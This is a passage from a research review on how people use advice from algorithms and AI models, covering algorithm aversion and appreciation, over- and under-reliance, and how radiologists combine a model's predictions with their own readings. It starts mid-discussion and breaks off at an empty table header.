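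Anchoring is a third possible explanation. The first estimate would hold the final one close to it, whoever the adviser is. The standard experiment can't test this well because every participant has to give an estimate first. Anchoring may contribute, but it can't explain why people give the same advice different weight when the adviser is described differently. It also fits poorly with the many participants who don't change their estimates at all, since anchoring should make changes smaller without preventing them.

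Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people worry more about bad advice than they value good advice, and so treat an average adviser much like a bad one. The pooled weights fit this idea, rising by five points from low to neutral adviser quality and by eleven from neutral to high. But the studies didn't measure adviser quality on a common scale, so the sizes of these increases are only suggestive.

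### Advice from algorithms and advice from people

Many researchers have expected people to discount advice from algorithms even more than advice from other people. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm that performs better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

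Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out why people often choose human forecasts over a model's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how successful business students had been. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own.

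Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster. Their confidence in it was about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen its forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce their confidence in their own forecasts. The same pattern appeared when the human forecaster was another participant, so pride in one's own forecasts can't fully explain it.

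Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters make predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these participants chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. The exception, a study of airline passengers, had about 100 people in each group, and a larger repetition found the effect.

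This choice is closer to assignment than to advice, because participants gave all ten cases to a single decider and could not move part of the way toward the model's estimates. Someone who refuses to hand over every decision might still give those estimates substantial weight, so these results don't show how people use a model's advice when they keep the decision.

Logg and colleagues measured weight of advice directly and changed only the label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The advice was an average of many earlier guesses, so it could truthfully be attributed either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. The algorithm label also led to more weight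 when people forecast the ranks of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average these researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Most participants in the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. This suggests that aversion is a reaction to seeing errors, which matters for hospitals because staff there use the same tool for years and see it fail.

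More recent evidence casts doubt on this account. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies in which feedback showed that the algorithm was good but imperfect. Participants still gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results may therefore depend more on how studies measure reliance than on whether people have seen the algorithm make errors. People who have seen a model fail may refuse to hand over their decisions but still move further toward its estimates than toward another person's. Nobody has settled this, since the two groups of studies also use different tasks. In a 2024 preprint, Logg and Schlund proposed that the conflicting results instead arise from the difference between hypothetical and real judgments.

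Meta-analyses have found that the preference depends on the situation and on how the study is designed. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. In other situations they prefer humans, by half a standard deviation on average. Appreciation is stronger in what people say about AI than in what they do with it. It is also stronger in experiments that show each participant only one kind of adviser, as most of the label experiments do.

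*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, reports that people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred it from a human, while people who only judged its content showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance, which may explain why participants who guess a stranger's weight are so open to an algorithm. A decision about an operation is far more personal for the patient. A radiologist fits neither case well, because the decision is about somebody else.

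People can prefer algorithms and still use them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. If people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 for the single person and 314/315, or practically 1, for the algorithm. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they moved further toward the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight.

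In their one comparison of the two groups, Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks, including two geopolitical forecasts, to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice of every kind. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from a person, but the public forecast more accurately with advice from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored the algorithm's advice. The professionals were a small sample of volunteers from email lists, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialists will give advice as much weight as online participants do.

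### Learning from advice

Advice can also affect people's estimates on later cases before they see any advice on those cases. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked 189 people to estimate flight distances between European capitals. After ten practice distances, some participants received another person's estimate before each final answer, while others received no advice. Final estimates were off by an average of 71% of the true distance without advice and 43% with it.

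Most of this improvement was already present in the first estimates. Participants who received advice were wrong by 47% before they saw the advice on that distance, so moving toward it accounted for only about 5 of the 28 points. The other 23 came from what they had learned on earlier distances. Schultze and colleagues think the advice showed people whether their estimates were generally too high or too low. In all three of their experiments, learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the benefit wherever the advice helped.

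The quality of the advice mattered in the second experiment, in which participants guessed the weights of household objects. Each adviser had ranked first, in the middle or last among 61 people in an earlier test.

| Adviser | Average error of first estimates |
|---|---|
| Best of 61 | 84% |
| Middle of 61 | 120% |
| None | 199% |
| Worst of 61 | 235% |

The difference between the worst adviser and no adviser could be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants learned roughly as much from a good adviser whether or not they knew how good that adviser was. All the advisers were people, and the students were doing unfamiliar tasks. Schultze and colleagues expect less learning when the adviser and the person advised are both already competent at the task, as a good model and an experienced radiologist might be.

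Weight of advice doesn't measure this kind of influence. A person who has picked up the adviser's sense of scale starts closer to the advice, so they may move very little even when most of their accuracy comes from the adviser. This learning also undermines the assumption, made in learning to defer, that a person's past answers predict their future ones. If staff work with a good model for a year, records from before it arrived may understate their current accuracy. Under pure assignment, staff couldn't learn this way because they would never see the model's answers.

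Learning can also have a drawback if people pick up the adviser's mistakes along with a sense of scale. Suppose the hospital's planner learns enough from the model to reduce their own spread on routine operations from 20 minutes to 12, but the correlation between the planner's errors and the model's rises from 0 to 0.5. A planner who still moves 37% of the way toward the model's estimate would now have a spread of 9.9 minutes instead of 13.1, slightly smaller than that of the model alone. But a planner who always used the best weight would see their spread rise slightly, from 8.9 minutes to 9.3.

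## Whether people can tell good recommendations from bad

When a model recommends an answer such as "fracture" or "no fracture", a radiologist who disagrees can switch to the model's answer or keep their own. If the model is more accurate than the radiologist, switching more often makes the radiologist more accurate, but only up to the model's level. To be more accurate than the model, the radiologist has to switch more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

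### Corrections and corruptions

Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question, sees the model's answer and then gives a final one. If the radiologist never abandons an answer that the model agrees with, the possible outcomes are:

| First answer | Model's answer | Radiologist keeps the first answer | Radiologist switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Nothing to switch to |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong (a corruption) |
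| Wrong | Right | Wrong (a missed correction) | Right (a correction) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing to switch to |

Advice changes the number of right answers in only two of these outcomes, so:

gain from advice = corrections − corruptions

Let A be the number of cases that only the model gets right, and B the number that only the radiologist gets right before seeing the model's advice. If the radiologist switches to the model's answer in a share c of the A cases and a share d of the B cases, the number of correct answers rises by cA − dB. A radiologist who can't tell good advice from bad switches equally often in both groups, so the gain is c(A − B). Since A − B is the model's lead over the radiologist, the radiologist's accuracy with advice then falls between their own accuracy and the model's. It can exceed both only if c is larger than d.

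In an invented example, Anna, Ben and the model each get 70 of 100 X-rays right on their own. The model is right on 20 of the X-rays Anna gets wrong and wrong on 20 she gets right, and the same is true for Ben. Each of them switches to the model's answer in 20 of these 40 disagreements.

| | Corrections (of 20 possible) | Corruptions (of 20 possible) | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15 | 5 | 80 |
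| Ben | 5 | 15 | 60 |

A manager who tracked only how often staff follow the model would see no difference between them.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Ben does a lot of both, so telling him to trust the model more, or less, would not solve his problem. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use the term *appropriate reliance* for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. They measure it by the share of possible corrections a person makes and the share of possible corruptions the person avoids. Anna scores 75% on both measures, and Ben scores 25% on both.

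Some studies collect only a final answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, classifies each decision by whether the participant followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right. This classification can't distinguish mistakes caused by the AI's advice from mistakes the participant would have made anyway.

People can come close to ideal reliance on some tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a mistake, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had right at first. Perhaps people often recognise the answer to a question once they see it, which is harder with a shadow on an X-ray. But when an AI system agreed with their mistake, even these teams missed 64.5% of the possible corrections.

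### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Researchers can count corrections directly only if people answer before seeing the model's advice, but asking for that first answer changes what people do next. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the model's output together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output.

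The eight changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and even when the software disagreed with them, they switched just 5% of the time. Of the findings the software flagged, they marked 65% as present, compared with 71% among the radiologists who saw the output from the start.

The software flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare findings just below and just above that threshold. Radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output marked 25% and 40%. Because this second group rarely revised their answers, most of their 15-point increase must come from differences between the findings themselves. The first group's increase was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of the flag's influence.

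This influence did not depend on whether the software was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, showing the output from the start raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the software was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. If these differences are real, early advice improves overall accuracy whenever the software is right more than two-thirds of the time. It was right on 94% of all findings, but overall accuracy was 91% with early advice and 90% without, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study.

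Radiologists who read human scans were also reluctant to revise their diagnoses. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans, and their answers were checked against biopsies. The model disagreed with a radiologist's first diagnosis on 22.6 scans on average, and the radiologist changed the diagnosis on 4.6 of them. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the model alone reached 69.3%.

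These averages suggest that the radiologists could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but switched too rarely to benefit much. If they changed only diagnoses that the model disagreed with, as was nearly always the case, they switched in about 3.4 of the 13.6 disagreements where the model was right (25%) and 1.2 of the 9 where it was wrong (13%).

At least a month later, Chen and colleagues showed the same radiologists their own accuracy and the model's from the first round. The radiologists then read 100 scans with the model's answer visible from the start. They agreed with the model slightly more often than before (78.4% against 75.5%), but their accuracy on the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds did not improve significantly. When they overruled the model in the second round, they were right 35.3% of the time. Because the radiologists both received feedback and saw the model's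 answer earlier, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why people rarely reverse a decision, including the effort already spent on it. They also cite evidence that people who reverse a decision feel more regret, even though reversing it improves outcomes. Some designers exploit this reluctance through *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can rely on the advice. An interface might require a first answer, show advice only on request, or make the user wait for it. According to Fogliato and colleagues' 2022 review of experiments with non-experts, such measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time. Among studies that only required a first answer, one found less reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

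Requiring people to answer before they see the model's advice is therefore most useful when the model is weak or the person is strong. With a model as good as the one in the prostate study, it mainly leads radiologists to keep their own mistakes. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Asking people to examine the reasons for an answer may work better than asking them to commit to one.

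### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score or an explanation could help people see which recommendations to doubt. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested these two aids on visual puzzles, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose the items so that the model was right on exactly six of every ten, so participants who always copied it would have scored 60%. Each group had 20 people. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the model was right and when it was wrong.

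| Task | Shown with the model's answer | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
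| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT questions, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and the people who saw these explanations clearly beat the model. On the visual puzzles, the differences between the kinds of support could be due to chance. The results may differ because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line against an LSAT question, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. The participants also saw far more errors than they would in ordinary use of a good model, which may have made them more alert.

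In a separate puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the model's answer and then the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Participants' confidence in their own answers stayed flat after the model's answer but rose after the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations from a language model made 301 participants more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

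Explanations can also make people follow both good and bad advice more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included example cases with explanations that listed only the features behind the model's answer. Participants who saw examples more often corrected their wrong answers when the model was right. But when the model was wrong, they kept their right answers less often than participants who received no explanation, by between 1% and 25%.

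This trade is worthwhile if under-reliance is the larger problem, as it was in Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues' *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024). For the study, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans in 2023 under three conditions: without advice, with a model's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. An annotation marks where to look again, so a doctor can check it directly.

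Confidence scores give people less to check, and people don't use them especially well. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a simple rule would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the participants who saw the model's two highest probabilities. The rule accepts the model's answer when those probabilities are far apart and keeps the participant's answer otherwise. The researchers worked it out after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

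The certainty an AI displays affects how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who saw no explanation rated their confidence at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Their ratings were 5.86 when its advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. People who feel almost as sure when the advice is wrong have little reason to reconsider it.

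### Effort and pay

People may accept advice that they could have improved on because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for this. A person earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working out an answer alone costs effort worth λ. If the person believes that the model is right with probability P_model and that they would be right with probability P_person, accepting the advice pays when:

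P_model ≥ P_person − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer loses nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, the last term is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without the advice should therefore accept any advice that is at least 63% likely to be right. This person over-relies on the model despite knowing exactly how accurate it is, so better explanations would help only if they also made checking easier.

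Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could counteract this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the model's answer and its confidence for each image, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image alone. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus a 3-pence bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for every right answer, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the model's confidence was low.

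| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the model was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the model | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often participants chose to accept the model's answers, but the drop overstates how much less they used those answers. Participants with a bonus on every image often chose to "solve" an image and then entered the model's answer. Some said they did this to collect the money.

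The gains in accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, using a test that gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise. But the overall difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The 7.4-point gain on images where people usually beat the model is more promising, but at 0.25 standard deviations it is also too small to distinguish from chance that way. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The bonus would therefore suit only an employer who values accuracy on each case more than the number of cases completed.

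### Social reasons for accepting or rejecting advice

Staff may also care how their use of a model looks to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers in the United States in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labour platform. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After giving a first answer for each image, they saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them that the system was right 85% of the time, a higher rate than any of them achieved.

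A human resources specialist then rated the workers, and higher ratings improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the ratings were supposed to reflect how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI help.

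Workers switched their answers on 30.5% of images when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when it was visible. Visibility did not significantly change the accuracy of their first answers, although they spent about two seconds longer on each.

When workers' reliance on the AI was visible, they became less willing to follow it but no better at choosing when to follow it. When reliance was private, workers switched answers on 30.5% of images and the advice raised accuracy by 23.8 points, or about 0.78 extra right answers per switch. The switch rate was 4.3 points lower when reliance was visible. Losing those switches at random should reduce the accuracy gain by about 3.4 points, to 20.4. Almog ran a simulation that cancelled random switches and got the same result. The actual gain with visible reliance was 20.3 points.

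Almog's model of this behaviour resembles Holstein and colleagues' formula with the sign reversed. A penalty for looking dependent makes people reject advice that is somewhat better than their own judgment, whereas effort in Holstein and colleagues' formula makes them accept advice that is somewhat worse. A worker who thinks the penalty is as bad as losing ten percentage points of accuracy will switch to the answer of an 85% accurate system only when less than 75% sure of their own.

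The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for using the AI. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and they were paid according to their partner's future accuracy. They still gave people lower ratings for using the AI, and three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not reduce the effect. When workers chose a trait for their public feedback, the share who picked confidence in their own judgment rose from 11.9% to 25.8% if the feedback might also reveal heavy AI use.

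Social pressure can push people toward a model as well. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images that people classified perfectly without help. Advice could therefore only introduce errors, yet many participants followed wrong recommendations. In an earlier version with 1,085 participants, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), they did so on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, depending on the study. Identical recommendations from people had less influence.

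Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of this to conformity, because discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly accounted for the effect. Participants also followed the AI less often when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences. Conformity and a wish to avoid effort explain this second result equally well, since higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. It is harder to explain by effort alone why human advice had less influence, although greater trust in algorithms could be the reason.

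The two sets of experiments are compatible. Almog's workers worried about a human evaluator who could see them relying on the AI, while Liel and Zalmanson's felt uncomfortable about disagreeing with the AI itself. A radiologist might feel both pressures. Doctors may follow the model less if their hospital publishes how often each of them follows it, and more if they have to justify every disagreement, but neither policy would make them better at spotting the model's errors.

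### What this means for deferred cases

Learning to defer assumes that the model doesn't influence people's answers on deferred cases. That assumption fails if people can see the model's answer, but the amount of influence varies widely between studies. When the model disagreed with their first answer, people switched 5% of the time in the veterinary study, 20% in the prostate study and 64% in Almog's private group.

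The model's influence is riskier on deferred cases than on cases in general, because the rule selects cases on which the person is more accurate than the model. Switching to the model's answer therefore has more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. In the invented hospital from earlier, the rule defers 40 blurred images, on which the radiologist is right 80% of the time and the model 60%. If their errors are independent, only the model is right on 4.8 of these images and only the radiologist on 12.8. To avoid losing accuracy, the radiologist would have to switch at least 2.7 times as often when the model is right as when it is wrong. The prostate radiologists' ratio was about 1.9. At their rates of switching, a radiologist shown the model's answers would get about half an image fewer right, on average, out of the 40. A radiologist who switched at random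 in half of the disagreements would get four fewer right.

A hospital that wants the assumption to hold should therefore hide the model's answer on deferred cases, so that radiologists can't copy it to save effort or reject it to look independent. It could show the answer if it has evidence that its own radiologists can tell when to follow it. The hospital also needs to train the rule on records of what radiologists decide without the model. If they already use the model, the hospital can ask them for a provisional diagnosis before they see its answer and train the rule on that. In the veterinary study, this extra step did not measurably lengthen the work.

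## How radiologists combine a model's prediction with their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to state the probability of disease. Probabilities show changes of opinion too small to switch an answer between "disease" and "no disease". For example, a radiologist who raises the chance of disease from 10% to 30% after seeing a model's prediction may still answer "no disease". The researchers also used the probabilities to calculate how much each radiologist should have changed their estimate. They then worked out which X-rays a hospital should leave to the model, which to a radiologist alone, and which to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction.

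### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Each X-ray came alone, with the model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model did not have this contextual information because it used only the image. The model was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on about 224,000 chest X-rays.

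For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest). Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

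Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, because no single one could rule out every source of error.

| Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each form, none of them twice | No comparison of the same X-ray with and without the model |
| 33 | The same 60 patients in all four forms, with at least two weeks between repeats | Radiologists might remember a patient |
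| 35 | 50 patients without the model, then the same 50 with it | Any benefit of a second look gets mixed up with the model's effect |

The average effects were similar in all three designs. In the design with two-week gaps, predictions that radiologists had seen in an earlier session had no detectable effect on their later readings, so memory probably mattered little.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. To establish correct answers, the researchers therefore had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, read all 324 X-rays along with the clinical histories. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it exceeded 50%, so accuracy in this study means agreement with these specialists.

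### Better predictions without better readings

Agarwal and colleagues compared the model with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding is given a higher probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' unassisted readings with the model's predictions scored 0.88, which suggests that the readings contained information missing from the predictions.

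The next table shows what happened when radiologists received the extra information. Distances are in percentage points. If the specialists judged a finding present and a radiologist gave it a 30% chance, the distance is 70 points.

| | X-ray alone | Change with the model's predictions | Change with the clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model's probability | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
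| Distance from the specialists' verdict | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists' assessments moved closer to the model's predictions but no closer to the specialists' assessments. The increase of 0.3 points is well within the range of chance. The radiologists also took slightly longer with the model's help. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

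The clinical history brought radiologists 0.9 points closer to the specialists, a 4% improvement. This gain is uncertain, partly because the specialists had also read the histories and so shared more information with radiologists who saw them. On the X-rays where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%, the gain was 0.4 points and could be due to chance. The gain disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues instead compared radiologists with the average of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, although that standard is biased against showing a benefit from the history.

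The choice of standard also affects how the model compares with the radiologists. When the standard was the average opinion of the other participants, the model beat 43% to 48% of the radiologists instead of 78%. The effect of showing its predictions ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point deterioration, depending on the standard, so the predictions did not help much on average under any of them.

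The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. When the model gave a finding a very low probability, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' readings closer to the specialists'. When the probability was in the middle of the range, the prediction made their readings worse. Predictions also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the readings of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

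People who ignore good advice miss a benefit, but that alone can't make their readings worse. To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues needed to model how radiologists combine two probabilities, their own and the AI's.

### The updating equation

They used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance of disease means odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

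Let R be the strength of the model's evidence. It tells us how many times more often the model gives this particular prediction to patients with the disease than to patients without it. If R is 1, the prediction says nothing about the disease. If R is above 1, it points toward disease, and if R is below 1, it points away from it. The equation is:

log(odds after seeing the model) = b · log(R) + d · log(own odds)

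The number *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the model's evidence, and *d* is the weight they give to their own reading. If both are 1 and R is correct, the equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, and it gives the best possible estimate from the two sources. A person who follows it is an *ideal updater*. A radiologist shows *automation neglect* if b is smaller than d, which means they give the model too little weight compared with their own reading, and *automation bias* if b is larger than d.

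A second mistake, *signal dependence neglect*, is to calculate R as if the model's prediction and the radiologist's own reading rested on separate evidence. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the correct R depends on what the radiologist has already concluded.

Suppose 20% of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist gives one patient a 10% chance of having it while a calibrated model gives 40%. If the two estimates were independent, R would be the model's odds divided by the odds for an average patient: (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) = 2.67. An ideal updater would multiply the radiologist's odds of 0.11 by 2.67, giving odds of 0.30, or a probability of 23%.

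The result can change if both estimates are based on the same feature of the X-ray. For example, the radiologist might say 10% because a shadow on the lung looks like a harmless old scar, while the model often gives about 40% to scars. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 X-rays to which this radiologist gives 10% show the disease, and that the model gives about 40% to 20 of those 100 and to 230 of the other 900. Then 20 of the 250 patients with both estimates have the disease, which is 8%. Here R is 0.78, so the model's 40% is weak evidence against the disease, even though 40% is twice the average patient's risk.

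### Why double-counting can do harm and under-weighting can't

Suppose a radiologist uses the correct R and gives full weight to their own reading (d = 1) but too little to the model (b between 0 and 1). They then adjust their probability in the right direction but not far enough, so it always ends up between their first opinion and the ideal probability.

A radiologist recommends follow-up if the probability exceeds some cutoff. In the experiment, the radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered an unnecessary follow-up about half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the cutoff at 33%. If a radiologist gives the model's prediction too little weight but it still moves their estimate across the cutoff, the ideal probability must lie even further beyond it. An ideal updater would therefore also change every decision this radiologist changes, though the radiologist misses some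 useful changes.

This protection doesn't apply to automation bias, which can lead a radiologist to move too far toward the model's prediction. A radiologist whose first estimate is 20% and who should move to 30% might move to 40% and order a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

Signal dependence neglect can do harm at any positive weight. Suppose a radiologist gives a 30% chance of disease and the model gives 40%, but the model's prediction adds no information beyond what the radiologist already got from the X-ray. The correct probability is still 30%, which is below the cutoff for follow-up. A radiologist who treats the 40% as separate evidence uses R = 2.67 instead of 1. Even with b at 0.26 and d at 1, the result is 36%, and the patient gets an unnecessary follow-up. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a more general theory to derive a similar loss from double-counting.

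In such cases, a radiologist who distrusts the model makes a smaller error. If the radiologist gave the model full weight while still treating its evidence as separate from their own, the probability would rise to 53%. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the model more, without teaching them that its evidence overlaps with theirs, could therefore make some of their readings worse.

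### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the model. For every reading they had the radiologist's unassisted probability, the model's probability and the radiologist's final probability. They still needed the ideal answer, so they trained a machine-learning program to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unassisted probabilities and the model's. The program learned how much the model's prediction added once the radiologist's opinion was known.

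They then tested three accounts of how radiologists use the model's prediction. A lower misfit score means that an account matches the data better.

| How radiologists treat the model's evidence | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As separate from their own, one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for shared evidence, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for shared evidence, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

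The account that includes signal dependence neglect fits far better than the other two. All three imply that radiologists gave the model's evidence much less weight than their own reading.

With the best-fitting weights, the radiologist who says 10% and sees the model's 40% calculates:

0.26 × log(2.67) + 0.88 × log(0.11) = 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.68

This corresponds to odds of 0.19 and a probability of about 16%. About half of the six-point rise comes from the model's evidence. The rest comes from d being below 1, which means the radiologists became slightly less sure of their own reading whenever the model gave a prediction. Even an uninformative prediction would have moved this radiologist from 10% to nearly 13%.

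Whether 16% is an improvement depends on what the model's 40% adds.

| What the model's 40% adds to the radiologist's reading | Ideal probability | Effect of moving from 10% to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence of disease | 23% | Closer, but not close enough |
| Nothing new | 10% | Further away |
| Weak evidence against disease, as with the scar | 8% | Further away |

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings in a similar way. For each reading, they compared how much evidence the model actually added with how much it would seem to add to someone who ignored its overlap with the radiologist's own evidence. They then measured how the model's prediction changed the distance between the radiologist's assessment and the specialists' verdict.

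| Evidence if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in distance | Change for an ideal updater |
|---|---|---|---|
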